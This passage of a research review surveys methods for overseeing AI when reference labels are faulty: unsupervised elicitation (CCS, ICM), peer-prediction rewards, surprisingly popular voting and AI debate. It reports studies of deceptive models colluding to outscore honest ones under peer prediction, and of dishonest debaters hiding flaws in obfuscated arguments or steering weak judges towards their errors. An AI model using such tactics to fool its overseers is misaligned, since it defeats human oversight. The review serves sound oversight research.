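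Specialists can sometimes give reliable information about hard items too by ruling out answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show that judgments such as "this is not a heart disease" are enough to give an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

A more basic difficulty with easy-to-hard generalization is that the right answer and the labellers' answer are the same on easy items. A model can fit the training data by learning either to answer correctly or to answer as the labellers would, and only its answers to harder items show which it has learned. In the running example, suppose the reliable labels cover only the 900 correctly labelled items. B matches 98% of them and A 95%, so developers would have no reason to prefer A based on the training data.

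### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels for training. It turns each claim into two prompts, one ending in a word such as "true" and the other in "false", and records the model's internal activations for both. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, then scores each prompt (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

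Training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss with two terms. The consistency term is lowest when the two scores are equal and opposite, since a claim and its denial can't both be true. The confidence term is lowest when one of the scores is strongly negative. Without the confidence term, a probe could minimise the consistency term by scoring every prompt zero.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", which is the label-swapping problem from Section 5. Researchers therefore try both directions and keep the one that scores better on labelled data.

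The loss also permits many other answers. With 1,000 claims, there are 2^1000 ways to mark either each claim or its denial as true, and all of them are perfectly consistent. The choice is narrower because a linear probe must be able to read the answers from the activations. Truth may be readable this way, but so may "what an American doctor would say". Canavan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS labelled claims by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them.

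### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add the requirement that the labels should predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

mutual predictability = sum over items i of log P(label i | item i, all the other labelled items)

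The probability P comes from a language model trained only to predict text, with the other labelled items in its prompt. If the labels follow one idea that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to predict from the rest. An inconsistency is a pair of labels that contradict each other, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true. Counting inconsistencies blocks the trivial solution of giving every item the same label. The constant α balances the two parts and starts at 50.

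There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few items, usually eight, at random.
2. It picks an item, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search.

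The last rule lets the search escape some poor early choices. In practice, ICM needed two to four steps per item. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out items, with CCS for comparison.

| | Benchmark's own labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
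| Solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Better of two chatbot answers | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

ICM almost matched the benchmarks' own labels. On the blog posts, the model did much better than the five human annotators, who got only 60% right. This is good evidence that a model can supply better labels than humans when it has the relevant ability.

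The result on chatbot answers is weaker evidence. One crowd worker labeled each training item, while each test label was the majority view of four people. ICM may have won by avoiding individual annotators' random mistakes.

ICM has clear limits. Wen and colleagues tested it on poems where the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because this rule was unrelated to anything the model had learned about what makes a poem good. They also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, but the scores came from another reward model. When the reward models were compared directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM.

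### Why a misconception can pass the test

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that features other than truth can satisfy logical consistency, and propose mutual predictability as the remedy. Mutual predictability rules out labels that follow no pattern, but a misconception can follow a pattern too. For example, someone who applies American guidelines everywhere will never call an answer both right and wrong, and anyone who has seen a few of their verdicts can predict the rest.

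In the running example, the true labels and the reference labels differ only on the 100 mislabelled items. Suppose that neither set contradicts itself and that the choice between them makes no difference to the other 900 items. Suppose also that, on the 100 mislabelled items, the model gives each reference label a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other reference labels, and each true label 0.8 when it sees the other true labels. The reference labels then lead in mutual predictability by 100 × log(0.9/0.8), or 11.8. With α at 50, that is a lead of 589 points. If the two probabilities were swapped, the true labels would win by the same margin. ICM finds the set of labels that is most coherent under the model, which is the true set only if the truth is more coherent under the model than the misconception.

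The search could also get stuck on a mistaken label. Once most of the 100 items carry it, it will often be the most likely label for the next item of the same kind. ICM would then keep proposing it, even if the true labels had a higher overall score.

ICM's 90.9% on common misconceptions is the best evidence against this worry. The wrong answers people often give could have formed a coherent set of their own, but ICM mostly found the true ones. However, these misconceptions are well known, so a model's training text probably contains many corrections of them. It may contain no corrections of mistakes that the labellers and most writers share, which are the ones an overseer would be most valuable for catching.

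### What happens when something stands out more than truth?

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods because true and false claims are equally common, every question has an answer, and truth is usually the most prominent difference between the claims. They built datasets without each of these advantages and ran the methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

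They tested plain prompting and "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model's own earlier verdicts serve as examples over several rounds. They also tested three kinds of probe: CCS, a probe based on principal component analysis (PCA) that uses the direction along which the paired activations differ most, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They did not run ICM, but they cite earlier work in which bootstrapped prompting produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

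For the first test, they took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and made one of the two stand out. They chose which one at random, so the distraction gave no information about which solution was right. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

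Real labellers are right much more often than the professor, who was right only half the time, so it is harder to detect when a probe has learned what they believe instead of what is true. In the running example, such a probe would be right on 90% of items and would look like a fairly good truth detector.

The next two datasets also had competing features. One contained statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly every method's verdicts matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The other dataset contained comments from a news site. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent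 to the model, even when the prompt specifies another.

### Unbalanced sets and unanswerable questions

Overseers often look for rare failures, so most available training items will not contain one. Canavan and colleagues therefore varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%.

A probe should have trouble when the solutions are all wrong or all correct. Before training it, the researchers take the average activation of all prompts ending in "true" and subtract it from the activation of each of those prompts. They do the same for prompts ending in "false". This stops the probe from simply detecting the last word. But if every solution is wrong, every prompt ending in "true" makes a false claim, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth. The same applies if every solution is correct.

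Surprisingly, CCS and PCA probes did at least as well when every solution in the training set was wrong as when the set was balanced. They did much worse when every solution was correct, which is closer to what developers would face when failures are rare. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it never uses this training set.

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. If G is the set of scores for maths and P the set for opinions, the researchers measure relative confidence as

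½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

This is 50% when the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% when the opinions all score near the middle of the maths scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Bootstrapped prompting was good at maths but equally confident about politics. CCS mostly separated the maths items from the political ones. An overseer like this would give firm verdicts on questions of taste, and people could not use its confidence to identify those questions.

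### Did combining methods help?

Canavan and colleagues suggested two possible improvements. One was to train a probe on the CCS loss and easy labelled examples together, so that the examples would steer it away from irrelevant features. The other was to combine up to 256 probes, either random or PCA directions, in the hope that some would track truth.

They weighted these ensembles in two ways. One gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled set. The other added probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the items. The second method needs no labels, but like any majority vote it fails when most of its members are wrong in the same way, so if most probes respond to political leaning, the ensemble will too.

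On the PolitiFact statements, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that did not follow political leaning more closely than accuracy. But no combination was reliable across the tests, and all were overconfident about political opinions. Giving every probe's scores the same variance made the ensembles worse on the test with the professor. Another group's method for removing distracting features made little difference to CCS or PCA.

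These tests are limited too, because the models gave immediate verdicts without reasoning first and are much weaker than current ones. The tests also did not cover weak-to-strong training or other methods that change the model itself. Some of the data is artificial, particularly the mixture of maths and politics. Still, the methods failed on fairly simple distractions, and developers would not have noticed the failures without true labels.

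### Where the labels return

Labels are still used in several places, and some of these uses matter more than others. Choosing the direction of a probe takes very little information. In the running example, a probe that tracks truth matches 90% of the reference labels and its reverse matches 10%, so even faulty labels are enough to choose the right direction.

Choosing between probes is different, because picking the one that best matches the reference labels would favour a probe that tracks the labellers' beliefs, just as it favours type B (Section 2). The same problem arises when choosing a layer, a training method or a point at which to stop training. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer on which CCS did best on the unaltered maths problems, and Wen and colleagues reported CCS's best result across layers. Both relied on benchmarks with known answers, which developers lack for the tasks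 where they most need these methods.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) shows how much a score based on true labels can help. On a test of chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score, the share of the gap recovered, computed from those labels. One of their methods, which recovered 93%, used contrast-consistent search (CCS) and chose the probe's direction by agreement with the weak supervisor.

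The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding data. Another method had recovered 78% of the gap, but when the researchers tried it on Anthropic's production data for chat preferences, it raised accuracy by only half a point, which is within the range of chance. They think their way of extracting the model's preferences gave too weak a signal, and that a better one might work. Without true labels, a developer could not have known that the method had failed.

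A few trusted labels could help here, just as they help to correct an average (Section 4). Li and Cai prove that the number of trusted labels needed to choose weights for several supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved. With k supervisors, there are at most k − 1 such differences, however large the student is. As in Section 7, one trusted label on a disputed item would be enough to distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the labellers' beliefs.

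## Can overseers be rewarded for truth when no one knows it?

The methods so far take the overseers' verdicts as given and estimate which are right. Developers could instead train overseers with a reward that is highest for honest verdicts. Economists have studied such rewards since the early 2000s, mainly for people who review products or papers when nobody can check their reviews.

### Why paying for agreement fails

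The simplest reward is for agreeing with other raters. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example of how this can discourage honesty. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer's own experience therefore says something about what the next buyer will experience:

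| Own experience | Chance that the next buyer's is good | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 71% | 29% |
| Bad | 54% | 46% |

A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If buyers are paid for matching the next report, this buyer does better by reporting "good", and the bad experience goes unrecorded.

The same thing happens to specialist knowledge. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes only "lynx", because other people are unlikely to know the species. An overseer that knows something most other overseers don't would have the same reason to hide it.

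### Paying for prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, pays raters for how well their reports predict other reports. The organiser knows the table above. When a rater reports an experience, the organiser looks up the matching row and pays according to the probability it gives to what another rater actually reports:

payment = log P(other rater's report | own report)

After a bad experience, an honest rater can expect a payment of 0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46, or −0.69. If the rater reported "good" instead, the organiser would use the wrong row, and the expected payment would be 0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29, or −0.75. Honesty therefore pays better, and the organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive.

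Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by changing strategy alone, but it isn't the only one. If everyone reports "good" regardless of experience, each rater receives log 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues suggest making the payments sum to zero, so that the raters can't all gain by colluding, and choosing whom to compare only after the reports are in. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, for yes-or-no reports, a slight change to the scheme can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other.

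Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding unverifiable reports and found the evidence that they work "sparse and weak". One reason is that people often don't understand how the payments work. That matters less for language models, since training can push a model towards whatever earns the reward even if the model doesn't understand the scheme.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Peer prediction in this form requires the organiser to know the probabilities. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks the respondents for predictions instead. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Accurate predictions earn points, and so do answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

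answer score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

If people predict that 20% will answer "no" and 40% actually do, each "no" answer earns log 2, or about 0.69. With an unlimited number of respondents, answering honestly is an equilibrium.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same comparison to choose the answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, and those who said no expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted on average, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

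Weighting votes by confidence would not have worked, because both groups were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct a model of two questions on which ideal respondents would give the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answers are opposite. Only the predictions distinguish them:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
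|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

### When is the surprisingly popular answer right?

On a yes-or-no question, the rule works exactly when people, on average, underestimate how many will give the right answer. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, proves that ideal respondents always underestimate this number unless everyone answers correctly. People who vote for an answer consider it more probable than those who don't, so by Bayes' rule the answer gets a larger share of the votes if it is right than if it is wrong. Respondents aren't certain whether it is right, so they predict a share between these two. On average, they therefore predict too few votes for the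 right answer.

The proof assumes a very large number of respondents who know how the votes would split if each answer were right. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once the right answer is fixed. Real people may not know how the votes would split. Suppose 95% of people say the moon landings happened, and they predict that 97% will agree. The other 5% say the landings were faked and predict that 90% will disagree with them. The average prediction for "happened" is then 96.7%, slightly more than the actual 95%, so "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer. The rule favours a minority whose size people underestimate, even if that minority is wrong.

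In tests on 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a split close to 50:50, which left little room for the rule's answer to differ from the majority's. Prelec and colleagues warn that the rule can fail when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading.

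The surprisingly popular rule removed a shared bias in art professionals' price judgments. They knew that most works are cheap, so they tended to guess low. Each had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the threshold for a verdict of "expensive" to about 25% of the votes.

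Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer is promising for overseers if a few of them know the right answer and also know that most others will get it wrong. If all of them share the same misconception, nobody votes for the right answer, so it can't be surprisingly popular.

### Surprisingly popular answers from language models

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule to language models. Instead of asking the models for predictions, they calculated them from how often the models' answers occurred together on other questions. They prove that the right answer's expected lead is no larger under the rule than under a majority vote if errors are conditionally independent and every model does at least as well as chance. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds.

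The calculated predictions also lack the outside knowledge that made the Philadelphia example work. In the running example, a panel of one A and two Bs might judge a mislabelled item that only A gets right. The prediction calculated from the overseers' rates of agreement is 1.96 votes for the wrong answer. That answer gets two votes, which makes it both the most popular answer and, because two is more than predicted, the surprisingly popular one.

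Ai and colleagues developed an "inverse" version of the rule and proved that it has an advantage over a majority vote. It also did better on UltraFeedback, the MMLU test and a dataset on maternal health. But it still relies only on the models' answers, so it has the ambiguity described in Section 7, where two opposite explanations fit the same votes.

### Peer prediction with a language model as the expert

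Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to supply the probabilities that Miller and colleagues' organiser had to know. Their method has three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer is being scored, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a third model, often much smaller, that estimates how likely the target's answer is. The expert does this once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it:

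source's score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source earns log 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and the scores are summed over all targets and experts. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict less informed ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

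The first of two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely each combination of answers is before seeing any. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer can't add information about someone else's answer. However, the label-swapping problem remains, because some dishonest equilibria can score equally well. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts knew it, the scores would not change.

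The second theorem allows different priors, provided that they come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. If n is the number of participants and m the number of experts, a sufficient condition is

m, n ≥ (16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L) / ε + K / δ)

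Here, I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far priors can differ, K is the number of possible answers, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. For a four-option question with I and L both equal to 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the theorem's guarantee requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem does not cover the main training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

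### Does it make models more truthful?

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They also had four copies of Llama answer questions from a set of about 37,000, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. The researchers used its scores to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers, then trained the damaged model to prefer the better ones.

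The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary judge's scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, although three of the four participants were honest. The same training had little effect on Llama models that had not been damaged, so the evidence that it restores truthful answers is stronger than the evidence that it teaches a model to correct its own misconceptions.

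The researchers also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The scores did this better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and the method worked even when they were more than 100 times its size. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can solve a problem itself gains little from the source's answer. A weak expert depends on that answer, so it is helped more by an honest one and harmed more by a deceptive one.

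The trend is uneven, though. When the participants were two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

Honesty and correctness are also different things. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

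| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones.

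The results also depend on the subject. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems to work best in subjects where answers are often easier to check.

The researchers suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. Faulty reference labels could bias this choice too.

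### Honest overseers can share an error

In the theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its "personal answer", even if that answer is wrong. B is honest in this sense because it believes its wrong answers on the 100 mislabelled items.

The running example shows what B would earn. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that an ideal expert knows how often each pair of overseers agrees. If two overseers agree on a share a of the items, each earns on average

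log 2 + a × log a + (1 − a) × log(1 − a)

This comes to 0.38 for two As, 0.26 for an A and a B, and 0.54 for two Bs. Averaging over all the other members of the panel gives:

| Panel | Score of each A | Score of each B |
|---|---|---|
| Two As and one B | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| One A and two Bs | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Two As and two Bs | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Three As and two Bs | 0.32 | 0.33 |

With three As and two Bs, the Bs still earn slightly more, although Dawid and Skene's model and the spectral method both rank the As first on that panel. With four As and two Bs, the As earn more. The Bs earn their reward without any intention to deceive, because their errors make each one's answers better at predicting the other's.

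Deliberate deception can be rewarded in the same way. The theorems consider only participants who deviate alone or settle into another equilibrium by altering their own answers, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out collusion. In a test with four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

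These deceivers had not agreed on what to say. Overseers that share a misconception would give the same wrong answers, so each one's answers should be even easier to predict from the others'.

### Shared style and other cheap signals

Answers can also predict one another because they share a style. The expert in Qiu and colleagues' method predicts the target's whole text, usually 300 to 1,000 words including the reasoning, so phrasing and layout can affect the score. The subtraction should remove much of the target's usual style, because the expert sees earlier answers by the target in both conditions. The researchers also mixed honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, and weaker experts still separated the two kinds better. But models that share habits on particular kinds of question could still have an advantage.

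Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a more general limit. Students who grade one another's essays can judge the quality, which takes effort, or just look at the length and formatting. If only their reports determine the payments, and the organiser doesn't know in advance how their judgments are related, no scheme can guarantee that honest judgments of quality pay best. The organiser can't tell from the reports whether the students are grading quality or just length and formatting.

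This does not contradict Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which assumes each participant has only one private answer to report or alter. Real overseers may have several pieces of information about an item, including its length and a prediction of what a typical labeller would say. Three As that judge honestly earn 0.38 each, but they would earn 0.54 each if they could predict the labellers' judgments and answered like Bs. If half the answers were long, and the As passed every long answer and failed every short one, they would always agree and earn log 2, or 0.69, the maximum here. Training on the reward could lead overseers to any of these strategies.

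Gao and colleagues found that trusted labels offer a simpler solution. The organiser pays raters for matching a trusted evaluator on a random sample of items and pays a fixed amount on the rest. If the payment is large enough to cover the effort, a rater's best strategy is to grade carefully and honestly, whatever the other raters do. They prove that this method needs fewer trusted labels than adding trusted labels to a peer-prediction scheme to make honesty its best-paid equilibrium, for every suitable scheme they knew of.

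In the running example, A would earn more than B under this scheme, unless the "trusted" evaluators shared the labellers' misconception.

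## Does debate between AI systems give a check that does not rest on labels?

Every method discussed so far uses verdicts on whole items, whether from labellers, trusted experts or other overseers. Debate requires less, because two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, only decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, because the liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

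The judge only has to rule on the step where the debaters end up disagreeing, and doesn't have to know the answer to the original question. Suppose one debater says that a patient in Osaka has high blood pressure, citing American guidelines, and the other replies that Japanese doctors use their own. The judge then only has to decide which guidelines apply in Osaka. Labellers who had never thought about national differences would probably get this right, so debate could correct their labels, but those who firmly believed that the American guidelines apply everywhere would get it wrong again. Debate therefore avoids the circularity only if the judge is right about the disputed steps.

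Critique and decomposition work similarly to debate. In critique, one system points out flaws in an answer, and a judge decides whether they are real. In decomposition, people or AI systems split a task into parts small enough to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two decomposition proposals, factored cognition and iterated amplification, as close relatives of debate. Labels can still enter through training. For example, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if it leads a model to the correct final answer, which requires an answer key.

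### What does the theory assume about the judge?

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that answers "yes" or "no". Alone, H can settle only questions that it can compute quickly. If one system may show it evidence, H can also settle questions where a "yes" has evidence that it can check quickly, a class called NP. If a second system may reply, the answer to a question q is "yes" when

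there is an argument x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = "yes"

With more turns, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, two perfect players can show who should win at Go by playing a game, and the judge only has to check that the moves follow the rules and count the score.

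But suppose the judge always counts stones in the corners twice. The game still has a winner, but perfect players will fight over the corners, and the result may be wrong for real Go. Perfect play leads to the answer that follows from the judge's rules, even when some of those rules are mistaken.

Later work reduced the number of judgments needed. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a fixed number of human judgments can be enough however long the computation is, even if those judgments are somewhat random. For example, a person might check work on a long legal contract by reading only a few sentences. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of queries a judge makes to the debate can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of queries.

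This saves human time, but each judgment then matters more, and the debaters influence which ones the judge makes. Suppose a judge consistently gets one step in 1,000 wrong, and these steps are scattered at random among arguments of 1,000 steps. The judge would be wrong about a randomly chosen step only 0.1% of the time. But about 63% of arguments (1 − 0.999^1000) would contain at least one such step, and a debater who knows where it is can steer the dispute towards it. Asking the judge again doesn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a few errors by the judge can also cause a large error in what a model learns.

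### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater may succeed even against a judge who makes no mistakes. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, a problem known as obfuscated arguments (*Debate update*, 2020).

The obfuscated arguments problem arises when debaters split a claim into many smaller ones. They may have little choice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning people can check step by step can be far too long for even an AI system to write out. Suppose a dishonest debater offers 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can work out which. An honest opponent who challenges one at random has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The opponent could insist that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest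 opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. According to Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), the prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough to check.

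The estimator can give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99% without finding the false one. Those probabilities imply that about one subclaim is false, which is enough to distrust an argument that needs all 100 to be true. Only the estimate for the false subclaim is badly wrong. The prover can't identify that subclaim either, and picking it would expose the flaw in the argument.

This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. If all 100 subclaims are true but the estimator can't verify them, it may assign each a probability of 99%, and a sound argument will look doubtful. The proof therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not drastically change the verdict on the main claim. A claim with several independent lines of support may meet this requirement, while a long proof in which every step is essential may fail it.

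The prover must also know how to answer the subclaims correctly. Irving stresses this requirement because, without it, a mathematical trick could make problems look stable when they aren't. Finally, the proof assumes that whoever checks the last, simplest claim gets it right, so the guarantee no longer holds if the labellers' misconception concerns such a claim.

Barnes praised the proof but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for breaking tasks into parts. Irving agreed that the question needs more experiments, and said that past ones had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem.

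Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the prover and estimator roles. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' average rewards were mostly negative or close to zero. Provers often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. The models never played well enough to test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, and Guan and Hou don't regard the results as a refutation of the theory.

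### Early experiments with hidden text

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual design, in which both debaters read the text and the judge sees only their debate.

In the first results, from 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't make human judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate between people with "consultancy", in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues made the same comparison with language models in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in these studies were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

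*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped less when judges could read the text themselves, and takes this as a sign that some of the benefit came from debaters finding relevant passages. Labellers with a misconception may already have all the relevant evidence and misread it, so these experiments are only a weak guide to whether debate would correct the misconception.

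### Can debate correct a mistaken judge?

A more relevant experiment started with judges who had mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, and the judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. They ran versions of this experiment with 507 people and eight AI models as judges. The table shows results for single judges, with no belief assigned to the models.

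| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single adviser did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined people's verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

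This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, although individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, on which people's beliefs tend to be weak. Labellers with a confident misconception about their own field may be harder to persuade.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after it, so debate reinforced the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges may partly have been following the instruction to hold the belief, but the results show that reading both sides doesn't always help.

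### Judges with a weakness to exploit

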